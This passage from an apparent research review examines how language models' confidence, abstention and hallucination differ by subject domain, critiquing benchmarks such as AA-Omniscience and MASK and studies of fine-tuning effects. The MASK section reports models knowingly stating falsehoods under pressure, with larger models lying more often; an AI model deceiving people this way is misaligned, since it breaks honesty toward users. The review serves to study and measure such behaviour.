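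Nel's ranking of the models by calibration is doubtful. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", but some models seem to have given their confidence in whichever answer they chose. GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once. Yet it must have answered "no" at least 76 times, because it got 65% of the questions right and the correct answer was "yes" for only 40% of them. If it answered "no" and gave "90%" to mean that it was 90% sure of "no", the scoring treated this as a 90% chance of "yes".

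Tests of this kind also expire. A model trained on data from 2026 may have read the answers.

### Matching facts by popularity or frequency

If a model has seen a legal fact and a medical fact about equally often, it has had a similar chance to learn both. The easiest way to estimate how often a model has seen a fact is by the popularity of its subject. Huang and colleagues grouped questions by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The tuned models' high-confidence errors were most common for fairly obscure but not completely unknown subjects, those with between 10 and 10,000 views.

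Page views measure readers' interest, not what was in the training text. When the training data is open, researchers can count how often a term appears in it. Jung and Gonen classed real terms as common if they appeared at least 500 times in Dolma and as rare if they appeared no more than 15 times. These counts measure actual exposure for OLMo-7B, which was trained on Dolma, but are only estimates for the other models they tested.

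Models' abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with their rates on rare real concepts, but only at 0.31 with their rates on common ones. Tests with invented terms may therefore provide some evidence of how a model handles real but obscure subjects.

Matching domains this way can be difficult. None of the legal terms was rare enough to meet Jung and Gonen's threshold, so they left law out of this comparison. The frequency of a name is also a poor guide to the frequency of a particular fact. "Cefepime" may appear thousands of times in a training corpus that mentions its dose for a child on dialysis only once. And a medical fine-tune has seen text that the base model has not, so the counts have to include that text.

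### Teaching invented facts

An evaluator can control exposure exactly by inventing facts and training models on them. For example, one copy of a model could learn about 200 invented drugs and another about 200 invented laws, with each fact appearing ten times in training. Both copies would then answer questions about all the drugs and laws, a crossed design that tests each copy on both a familiar and an unfamiliar domain.

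Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts in their SliCK study but decided against it. If the subject and the answer are both invented, the test covers only a small part of ordinary learning, because most new facts concern people and places that a model has already seen in training. If the subject is real, the new fact may contradict an old one. Teaching a model that Barack Obama was born in London replaces a fact it had probably already learned instead of adding a new one.

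Training a model on a fact also doesn't guarantee that it learns the fact. Models learn new facts more slowly than they learn to repeat facts they already know, so the evaluator should use repeated sampling to check what each copy has learned. The training can change behaviour as well as knowledge, and Gekhman and colleagues found that learning new facts can make a model hallucinate more about old ones. As a control, the evaluator can train another copy in the same format on facts the model already knew.

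### Supplying or withholding the fact

The evaluator can also put the knowledge in the prompt. For example, the evaluator can give a model a page about an invented drug and ask for the dose. One version of the page includes the dose and the other leaves it out. The model can't remember a dose for a drug that doesn't exist, so the difference in its confidence between the two versions shows how strongly it responds to having the answer. Similar pages about invented laws would let the evaluator compare domains while keeping the model's knowledge nearly equal.

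The test of missing details by Şenol and colleagues used this idea. The version that includes the fact also tests whether the model can read the document accurately, because a model that reads poorly could otherwise appear to be bluffing. Background knowledge can still affect the result if a model guesses the missing dose from similar drugs. A model that detects a gap in a document may not detect one in its memory, so good results here might not carry over to questions without a document.

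### Eliciting beliefs before testing honesty

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate honesty from accuracy by first finding out what a model believes. They ask about a fact three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions if the fact has a yes/no answer. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A separate prompt puts the model under pressure to say something false, for example by asking it to write a misleading press statement. Another language model then extracts the claims so that the researchers can compare them:

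- If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, the model has lied.
- If the belief contradicts the truth, the model is inaccurate.

A model that believes something false and repeats it under pressure is inaccurate but honest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

This separation applies only partly to uncertainty. MASK treats a belief as a single answer, with no degree of confidence. If a model's neutral answers disagree, MASK records "no belief", and it classes noncommittal statements under pressure as evasion, counting neither as a lie. But a model that gives a different answer each time and then sounds certain is the typical case of dishonesty about uncertainty, and MASK excludes it. To include such cases, an evaluator would need a separate measure of how sure the model is. Repeated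 sampling could provide one, though it would still miss errors the model makes consistently.

Knowledge also affects the honesty score itself. Larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so they can lie on more examples. This may explain part of the link between size and dishonesty, and calculating the rate of lying only over examples with a consistent belief would avoid the problem. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that one of MASK's six prompt types gives the model the relevant facts, so there is no need to ask what it believes.

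Because these methods remove different confounds, an evaluator can often combine them:

| Method | Confounds it removes | Confounds that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from repeated sampling | Differences in how often variants are right, within or between domains | Consistent errors, grading mistakes, knowledge that never appears in answers |
| Invented things | Differences in knowledge of the answer | Skill at spotting fakes, general reluctance to answer |
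| Real and invented terms together | General reluctance mistaken for knowledge of one's limits | Choice of invented terms, exaggerated claims about real ones |
| Events after the cutoff | Memorised answers | Background knowledge, different cutoffs, uneven difficulty |
| Matching by popularity or frequency | Much of the difference in exposure | Rare facts about common subjects, private training data |
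| Teaching invented facts | Unknown differences in exposure | Facts seen but not learned, changes in behaviour from the training |
| Supplying or withholding the fact | Differences in memory | Reading ability, guesses from similar cases |
| Eliciting beliefs first | False beliefs mistaken for lies | Degrees of confidence, inconsistent beliefs |

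## What do released models show when they are compared domain by domain?

Released models usually differ in training data, size and tuning at once, so comparing them rarely isolates one cause. A comparison can still show how much models that get the same number of questions right differ in caution, and whether those differences are the same in every subject.

### Equal accuracy, different caution

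In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, asked 36 models 6,000 factual questions. The models had no search or other tools. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each has a short, exact answer, such as a date or a version number. In the prompt, the researchers told each model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

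These are four of the results from November 2025. The last column multiplies the hallucination rate by the share of questions that the model did not get right:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

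Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) each failed to answer about 3,660 questions correctly. Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 2,340 of them and GPT-5 to about 2,960. Both models had the same questions and instructions and got about the same number right, so a difference in disposition is a more likely cause of GPT-5's 620 or so extra wrong answers than a lack of knowledge.

In Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, even though its accuracy was less than half of Opus's. This result is also hard to explain by knowledge alone. If models gave wrong answers instead of admitting uncertainty mainly because they lacked the knowledge to detect their mistakes, Haiku's rate should have been among the highest. The next two lowest rates also belonged to Anthropic models, so caution may depend partly on how a developer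 trains its models.

Grok 4 and GPT-5 are not perfectly matched. Abstaining lowers accuracy because some of the skipped guesses would have been right. If Grok 4 had answered another 620 questions and got 10% of them right, its accuracy would have been 1 percentage point higher. The two models also missed different questions, and more of GPT-5's misses may have been near misses. GPT-5 also wrote, filtered and revised the questions. Jackson and colleagues warn that this could favour GPT-5 models, though it could also hurt them if the difficulty filter selected GPT-5's own mistakes.

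### Domain rankings mix knowledge with caution

Different models led in different domains. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

These rankings use a *net score*, the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. The score rewards both knowledge and caution, so the leader can change between domains even if no model's disposition does. Suppose that in every domain Claude 4.1 Opus had a hallucination rate of 48% and Grok 4 had one of 64%. If both got 36% of law questions right, Claude would score 5 and Grok −5. If Grok got 43% of health questions right and Claude still got 36%, Grok would lead 7 to 5.

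Hallucination rates for each domain would show whether caution really changes. With accuracy and net score written as fractions,

hallucination rate = (accuracy − net score) / (1 − accuracy),

so accuracy for each domain would be enough to calculate them. But the published domain charts give only net scores, rescaled so that green marks the best model in each domain and red the worst. The questions that Jackson and colleagues released to the public don't fill the gap. There were only 600 of them, about 100 per domain on average, and the researchers warn that domain results from so few are unreliable.

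Grading rules could also create differences between domains. The grader counts "25" as partially correct when the answer is 24.8, and a partially correct answer doesn't count as a hallucination. But it counts "1.5" as wrong when the answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library. A model that tends to leave off the last digit would therefore seem to hallucinate more in software engineering than in subjects with ordinary measurements. A hedged guess counts as an abstention even if it includes the right answer, so the benchmark can't separate hedging from declining to answer.

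### New questions lowered the scores of unchanged models

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 public questions and those that had become too easy for current models, added new ones, and corrected errors. Most models scored lower as a result, although the models had not changed.

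Removing easy questions affects net scores and hallucination rates differently. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its net score is 40 and its hallucination rate is 50%. If the evaluator removes 30 of the questions the model got right, its net score falls to 14, but its hallucination rate is still 50%. If more of the removed questions came from health than from law, the drop in net score would make the model seem to have become less reliable in health than in law. Adding new questions can change the hallucination rate too, because it changes the set of questions the model can't answer correctly.

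Changes in grading also affect scores. Jackson and colleagues graded answers with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while version 1.1 uses GPT-5.6 Luna. In August 2026, before the new question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores after improving the grading of several benchmarks, including this one.

Current models do far better than those of 2025, even on the harder questions. The best net score in November 2025 was 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* now puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

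The differences in caution are still very large. By the formula above, Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score imply a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply an accuracy of about 59%, 9 points below Fable's. But Carbon gave no answer or only a partial one on about 37% of questions, against about 10% for Fable. If Carbon had answered those questions and got a quarter right, it would have matched Fable's accuracy. When models abstain at such different rates, accuracy is a poor measure of what they know.

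### Four small models, subject by subject

Cacioli did publish separate results for each domain, but from an internal signal instead of what a model tells the user. The study gave four open models 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, which set how randomly it chooses its words, making 224,000 answers in all. The confidence signal is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens (words or parts of words):

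confidence = (1/*L*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ

*L* is the number of tokens, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i*, given the tokens before it. For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average log probability is −0.34, equivalent to a probability of 0.71 for each token. This average depends on how predictable the wording is as well as how sure the model is of the fact.

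The table gives the normalised metacognitive information at a temperature of 1, where 0 means that confidence reveals nothing about whether an answer is right:

| Domain | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 tuned | Mistral | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and politics | 0.297 | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.143 |
| Arts and literature | 0.324 | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.191 |
| Geography | 0.284 | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.084 |
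| Science and technology | 0.256 | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.079 |
| Pop culture | 0.331 | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.275 |
| Sports | 0.269 | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.127 |

Confidence was least informative in science and technology for every model, though for Gemma 2 the gap to geography is only 0.005.

A pattern that all four models share may come from the questions, so comparing the two Llama variants is more informative. The six domains range from 0.256 to 0.331 in the base version and from 0.140 to 0.350 in the instruction-tuned version, so tuning made the signal much more uneven across domains. An evaluator who tested only arts would have found almost no change, one who tested only science a large loss, and one who tested only sports a gain.

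Sampling error probably doesn't explain this. The intervals Cacioli gives for the whole test imply a standard error of about 0.03 for a domain the size of science, which has 634 questions. The interaction between the two variants and these two domains is 0.197, with a standard error of about 0.06 if sports has about as many questions as science.

Higher accuracy isn't a likely explanation either. Tuning raised accuracy over all domains from 48% to 58%, and this measure tends to fall as accuracy rises above 50%. But the measure fell by 45% in science, whereas in the earlier example with constant sensitivity and criterion, raising accuracy from 50% to 90% lowered it by only about a fifth.

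A system can use this signal to decide which answers to show. If each model gave only the more confident half of its answers, accuracy would rise from 48% to 74% for the Llama base version, from 58% to 83% for the tuned version and from 63% to 80% for Gemma 2. Gemma 2 is the most accurate without the filter but gains the least from it.

In most of the models, changing the temperature affects accuracy but leaves confidence about as informative as before. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1, accuracy fell, but the informativeness of confidence varied by no more than 0.027 for the three tuned models. For the Llama base version it varied by 0.103, with confidence becoming more informative as accuracy fell.

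### How two corrections changed the ranking of models

Cacioli has published three versions of this study. The first used the ratio meta-*d*′/*d*′, and replacing it with the information measure reversed the main finding about how the models differed.

In the second version, the models' ranking by information was the reverse of their ranking by accuracy, but this result depended on the grader's bias against long answers. The grader accepted an answer if it exactly matched a listed answer or if its text was at least 85% similar to one. If the listed answer is "Canberra" and a model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the similarity is only about 36%, so the grader marks the answer wrong. This penalised Mistral, the wordiest model, most heavily.

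In the third version, the grader also accepts a longer answer if it contains a listed answer word for word. Agreement with human graders rose from 76% to 86%, and the results on TriviaQA changed as follows:

| Model | Accuracy, old grader | Accuracy, new grader | Information, old grader | Information, new grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 43% | 48% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral | 43% | 56% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
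| Llama 3 tuned | 54% | 58% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 | 60% | 63% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

The old grader raised Mistral's information score the most, perhaps because Mistral's low-confidence answers tended to be longer, which meant that its confidence predicted which answers the grader would wrongly reject.

The correlation between accuracy and information is now −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions. Even −0.80 is weak evidence with only four models, because a third of all possible rankings would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative. Cacioli no longer claims that more accurate models have less informative confidence. He still describes Gemma 2 as the least informative on both sets of questions, but Mistral scores lower on Natural Questions in the paper's own figures, at 0.085 against Gemma 2's 0.108.

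The variation between domains remained after both corrections, but the details changed. Gemma 2's weakest domain was geography in the second version, while science is the weakest for all four models in the third. Cacioli also withdrew the claim that arts and literature was every model's strongest domain, which was true only before the tables included pop culture and sports.

The new grader still makes mistakes. People checked a sample covering seven models and found that 18.4% of the answers it rejected were right. For a model with a measured accuracy of 58%, that error rate would understate accuracy by almost 8 points. The rate also varied by a factor of 2.4 between models, so small differences in their ranking remain doubtful.

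### The same model at two levels of precision

Developers often *quantise* a model, storing its internal numbers with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) gave the same 3,000 trivia questions to two versions of the tuned Llama 3 model, one with about 5 bits per number and one with 16. Confidence was again the average log-probability of the answer.

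| Domain | meta-d′/*d*′, 5 bits | meta-d′/*d*′, 16 bits | AUROC, 5 bits | AUROC, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.606 | 1.542 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.615 | 0.470 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.210 | 0.798 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 1.352 | 1.436 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

The main finding is that the ranking of domains changes with the model's numerical precision. Arts went from the lowest meta-d′/*d*′ ratio to the highest, and the two rankings had a correlation of zero. But this finding depends entirely on that ratio, which Cacioli dropped from the larger study. The ranking also seems to change when precision stays the same. Science had the 5-bit model's lowest ratio on an earlier set of questions (0.788) and its highest on these (1.352).

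AUROC doesn't depend on the rejected ratio, and by this measure the four domains rank in the same order at both precisions, with science lowest. Four domains can be ordered in 24 ways, so two rankings would match by chance about 4% of the time. At 16 bits, the highest and lowest domains differ by less than 0.04, and each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.02. On balance, the study therefore gives some evidence that quantisation doesn't change the ranking of domains.

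The 16-bit results also suggest that science isn't simply the domain where this model knows least. The model got 70% of the science questions right and 65% of the arts questions, but its confidence separated right from wrong answers better in arts. These accuracy figures predate the corrected grader, so the 5-point difference is uncertain.

Cacioli made this comparison after training failed to improve the signal in science. The training increased the model's confidence in right answers to science questions and doubled the average confidence gap between right and wrong answers, from 0.076 to 0.152 on the log-probability scale. It also widened the gap in geography from 0.106 to 0.156. Training on geography widened the gap in science from 0.076 to 0.133, but in geography only from 0.106 to 0.115. The effect on average confidence clearly extended beyond the domain of the training questions. Meta-d′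 did not reliably improve, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

### The same questions in five languages

An evaluator can put the same question to a model in several languages, whereas legal and medical tests contain different questions. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) used 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The researchers prompted the models to include a phrase of certainty or doubt in each answer, and human raters classed GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong.

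Their measure of overconfidence is the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, it was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. But GPT-4o also made fewer mistakes in English overall:

| Language | All answers: share wrong | Strongly worded answers: share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 11% |
| French | 24% | 16% |
| German | 22% | 15% |
| Japanese | 23% | 15% |
| Mandarin | 24% | 18% |

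In every language, strongly worded answers were wrong about 6 to 8 percentage points less often than answers overall, so most of the difference between English and Mandarin could come from accuracy. This is even clearer for Llama 3.1 70B, for which the measure mostly shows how often the model was wrong. In German, 66% of its strongly worded answers and 66% of all its answers were wrong. In English, the figures were 36% and 33%.

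How often GPT-4o used strong wording is better evidence of a difference in expression. It used strong wording in 42% of English answers and 80% of Mandarin ones, although accuracy differed by only 5 points. Of the strongly worded answers, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin, so about 5% of all English answers were both strongly worded and wrong, compared with 14% of all Mandarin answers. A Mandarin speaker would therefore see such errors about three times as often, a larger difference than the error rates alone suggest.

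Even so, the same disposition may sound different in another language. Rathi and colleagues cite linguistic research showing that Mandarin and German speakers tend to use more strong expressions, while Japanese speakers hedge more. GPT-4o followed this pattern, using weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese answers. The raters also agreed less about Mandarin phrases (0.26) than English ones (0.45), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

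Readers adjust to these habits too. In a separate test, bilingual participants saw the beginning of an answer to a hard geography question and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded answers 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% in English, and they also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese. The same hedge may therefore discourage reliance less in Japanese than in English. If lawyers and doctors also hedge differently, counting a model's hedges in each field could mislead an evaluator in the same way.

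### What observation alone cannot settle

Suppose Artificial Analysis published hallucination rates by domain, and one model had a rate of 90% in health and 70% in law. The model might need less confidence to answer a health question, its confidence signal might be less accurate in health, or health might have a larger share of near misses. Any one of these differences could produce those rates. Data on the model's confidence in each question and its answers when asked repeatedly would help to separate these causes, but few public comparisons include both for the leading models.

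Better measurements still wouldn't show what caused a disposition. Grok 4 and GPT-5 come from different companies and differ in too many ways for their results to show which part of training made GPT-5 less likely to abstain. The two Llama models share an origin, but instruction tuning can change how a model writes, what it can recall and which answers training rewards, all at once.

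## What happens to confidence when a model is trained on one domain?

Training on medical text is meant to give a model medical knowledge, but it may also change how readily the model commits to answers on other subjects. (By contrast, Steyvers and colleagues found that training aimed at confidence itself left accuracy almost unchanged.) To measure the side effect of medical training, an evaluator can train three copies of the same base model. One copy learns new medical facts, another learns the same number of new facts across eight subjects, and a control practises the same question format on facts the base model already knew. The base model and all three copies then answer questions in medicine and in law, a subject none of the copies studied.

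Suppose confidence about law rises by 10 points in the medical copy, 10 in the eight-subject copy and 4 in the control. Practising the format then accounts for 4 points, and learning new facts of any kind accounts for the other 6. If confidence had risen by only 4 points in the eight-subject copy, the extra 6 in the medical copy would come from its narrow medical training. Each experiment below covers part of this design.

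### Training on one programming language or eight

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate it. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* tested six models for this effect, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and o1, using multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, with between 90 and 1,000 questions per language.

The researchers measured confidence in two ways. For *absolute confidence*, the model gave a number from 0 to 1 with its answer. For *relative confidence*, the model saw two questions and chose the one it was more confident it could answer correctly. The researchers used a chess-style rating system to turn these choices into a score for each question, then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

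They then trained models on one of eight languages, including Python and Prolog, or on all eight. The table gives three kinds of correlation between "overestimation" and accuracy:

| Models | Spearman (ranks) | Pearson | Kendall (ranks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.775 | 0.640 | 0.592 |
| Trained on one language | 0.921 | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| Trained on eight languages | 0.831 | 0.755 | 0.676 |

The study concludes that specialising strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect, but these figures don't support that. If models overestimated themselves most where they perform worst, overestimation would correlate negatively with accuracy, but all the correlations are positive. In discussing the base figures, the study itself describes overestimation as "higher for models and domains that are more high performing", which is the opposite of its main finding.

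Overestimation may correlate positively with accuracy because of how it is defined. In these tables, it is absolute confidence minus relative confidence, so accuracy is not part of the calculation. Relative confidence only ranks a model's questions against each other, so it can't show whether the model is too sure overall. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in Python and 50% in Prolog, and is right exactly that often. If its relative scores average 0.6 in Python and 0.4 in Prolog, its "overestimation" is 0.3 in Python and 0.1 in Prolog, which correlates positively with accuracy even though the model is perfectly calibrated in both languages.

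The identical correlations for 37 languages and for six models are a further problem. Six models could not have produced a rank correlation of 0.775 without ties. Spearman's correlation for *n* models is

1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's rank on one measure and its rank on the other. With six models this is 1 − Σ*d*²/35, and Σ*d*² is always an even number, so the nearest possible values to 0.775 are 0.771 and 0.829. The row for models is probably a copy of the row for languages.

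The base row in the training experiment repeats these figures too. They came from multiple-choice questions on 37 languages, whereas the training experiment used eight languages and a dataset of code-writing tasks. For code-writing in those eight languages, the study separately reports a correlation of 0.734. The correlations of 0.775 and 0.921 may therefore come from different tests. The rise may also be chance, because a correlation of 0.921 across eight languages has a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.99.

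Even a sound correlation would show only how regular the pattern is, not how overconfident the models are. It would be more useful to compare stated confidence and accuracy before and after training, separately for the trained language and the other seven. If a model trained on Prolog became more confident about Dart without answering more Dart questions correctly, that would suggest a change in disposition. The study doesn't report this breakdown, and the regression artefact alone could produce the overconfidence its models showed in rare languages.

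### Medical specialists

In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on medical text. In one test, each model saw a medical term in a patient's record and chose its definition from five options. In the other, it decided whether a word in the record was jargon that a layperson would be unlikely to understand. Half of these words were jargon.

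| Test | Guessing | Instruct | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition | 20% | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Recognising jargon | 50% | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The specialist did slightly worse at choosing definitions, but this could be chance. The gap shrank to 0.3 points when Keng and Sun removed the prompt's instruction to act as a clinical assistant. The gap in recognising jargon is more reliable, and stayed between 4 and 9 points under every wording they tried.

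UltraMedical was also more overconfident on both tests. Confidence here means the model's probability for its chosen letter, not any statement in its output. Among high-probability answers, fewer of UltraMedical's were right.

The errors suggest why. UltraMedical got 368 words wrong that Instruct got right, and 367 of them were ordinary words, such as "elevated" and "vaccination", that it labelled as jargon. Instruct got 197 words wrong that UltraMedical got right, and 196 of them were real jargon that it missed. There were 1,495 words of each kind, so UltraMedical applied the jargon label to real jargon 13 percentage points more often than Instruct did, and to ordinary words 24 points more often. This looks mostly like a bias towards answering "jargon". A model could make these mistakes because training made it more likely to treat words in medical records as technical, even if it had lost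 no medical knowledge.

Keng and Sun found more evidence for this by changing how much each internal component contributed to the answer. Turning down components that favoured the "jargon" label raised UltraMedical's accuracy by 3 points, while the same procedure lowered Instruct's by 1 point. The method measures only each component's direct effect on the answer, so training may also have changed indirect pathways.

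Keng and Sun built a similar test from materials-science abstracts, but they report only Instruct's result, 73.9%. UltraMedical's result could have shown whether it also calls too many ordinary words jargon outside medicine. If it did, the leaning would not be specific to clinical text. If it performed like Instruct, the problem would look confined to medicine. Ordinary reading questions would then show whether its overconfidence extended beyond identifying jargon.

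The cause would still be uncertain, because UltraMedical's training differed in more than its subject. Keng and Sun tried to train their own controlled version, but it was not reliable enough to use.

Other comparisons disagree about whether medical specialists are worse calibrated:

- *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 44 points for a medical version of LLaVA-1.5 on questions about medical images, against 28 points for the general model Molmo-7B. These models have different origins, so medical training may not be responsible.
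- *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) found the opposite on simple medical facts. The specialists Meditron-7B and MeLLaMA-13B were better calibrated than general models. But the general models included versions with only 3 billion parameters, so size may explain part of the difference.
- Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, gave ten open models 1,810 questions from 11 clinical specialties and found no consistent advantage for the two biomedical models in estimating uncertainty. The larger one was less accurate than Llama-3.1-70B in seven of the 11.

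In Testoni and Calixto's results, good discrimination also did not guarantee good calibration. The small general model Llama-3.2-3B was the best at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, yet it was among the worst calibrated. All three comparisons used only medical questions, and none included a legal or financial specialist model.

### New facts and forgotten ones

Gekhman and colleagues, whose 2024 study linked learning new facts to more errors about old ones, trained PaLM 2-S on sets of equal size, varying the share of facts it didn't know. A straight line described its accuracy on other questions well:

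accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

*K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. A model that has learned a set of only known facts would score about 44%, while one that has learned a set of half known and half unknown facts would score about 36%.

Some of the harm spread to other kinds of question. Learning where places are located, for example, could make the model worse at naming who founded a company. The penalty for unknown facts was 3.0 on kinds of question absent from training, compared with 8.3 on those included in it. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning to give answers with no basis in what it knew. That would be a change in disposition, but they measured accuracy, which also falls if a model forgets facts.

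*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reproduced the effect in newer models and tested that explanation. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell to 78%. A control trained only on known facts ended at 96%, so further training alone did not cause the fall.

The researchers then taught the model invented facts about things with realistic names or random codes. Learning that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece led to mistakes about real cities such as Milan, while even a million facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting. New facts seem to interfere with similar ones already in memory, since the names should not have mattered if the model had merely learned to answer without a basis. When the researchers also trained the model to keep its outputs close to those of an earlier version, accuracy fell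 by only about 2 points, and it learned almost as many new facts.

On this account, new facts about drugs should damage a model's knowledge of similar drugs more than its knowledge of contract law. The experiment doesn't rule out that the model's disposition also changed, because it tested the model on facts it had known, not on questions it could never answer.

Forgetting also lowers accuracy, so it can raise the overconfidence score even if the model's disposition stays the same.

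Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the concentration of new facts also matters. They taught models the birth year, death year, university and field of study of invented people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about these four kinds of fact, with every fact of one kind new to the models. Accuracy fell by more than half on other facts of that kind, and fell less on the other three kinds and on real-world questions.

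Training on new facts did much more damage when the training set contained no known facts of the same kind. Adding a few known facts near the end of training largely repaired the damage. In further tests with reasoning questions, errors spread more through similar wording than through similar meaning. A crossed study that uses one template for medical and legal questions could therefore find more errors spreading between the domains than users would see.

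### What a model does when it doesn't know

Forgetting concerns what a model can recall. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how training sets the response to questions beyond its knowledge. A model that can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions can still reduce its error by learning what sort of answer they usually have. Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess":

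*P* = argmin Σ *L*(*P*, *s*ᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples. *L* is the training loss, *s*ᵢ is the response that example *i* rewards, and *P* is the single answer distribution that minimizes the total loss when the model uses it for all these examples.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B. When the training answers to unfamiliar multiple-choice questions were always B or C, the model leaned towards B and C on new unfamiliar questions but still tended to choose the right answer to familiar ones. In a trivia test, they replaced the training answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the model then abstained more as questions became less familiar. When they instead used "I don't know" as the answer to the same number of randomly chosen training questions, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

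Rewards had a similar effect. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four options loses 1.75 points on average. Models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when there was no penalty for it.

Gekhman and colleagues tested the "I don't know" method on a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. Wrong answers fell from 57% of test questions to about 22%, while right answers fell from 43% to 36%. A model fine-tuned on medical questions that always come with an answer may therefore learn to guess, even if every training answer is correct.

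Kang and colleagues trained and tested models on the same kind of questions, so their results don't show whether a habit learned in medicine carries over to law. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that such a habit can carry over. Shi, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either medical exam questions or general trivia, then gave it unanswerable questions from outside medicine, such as questions with false premises. Both kinds of training made the model less likely to admit that it didn't know.

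Trivia training seems to have mainly changed how the model expresses uncertainty. The model recovered much of its tendency to abstain within 60 steps of further training. A simple classifier trained on the original model's internal activity could still tell answerable from unanswerable questions in the fine-tuned model. However, the classifier may have been detecting the odd wording of false premises rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

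Shi and colleagues also partly reversed the effect of medical training by restoring selected parameters to their original values, with a small adjustment based on 256 examples. Averaged over five tests, the model refused unanswerable questions 35 percentage points more often than answerable ones before this repair, and 46 points more often afterwards. Its accuracy on medical questions barely changed, so new knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the damage. But the study included no unanswerable medical questions, so it can't show whether the training did more damage inside medicine than outside it.

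### Overconfidence from familiar facts

Training a model only on familiar facts can also cause problems. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that it made calibration worse. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on science questions, varying the share it already knew. Calibration error rose with the share of known questions, both on similar questions and on separate science and mathematics tests. During training on known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas the two rose together during training on unknown questions.

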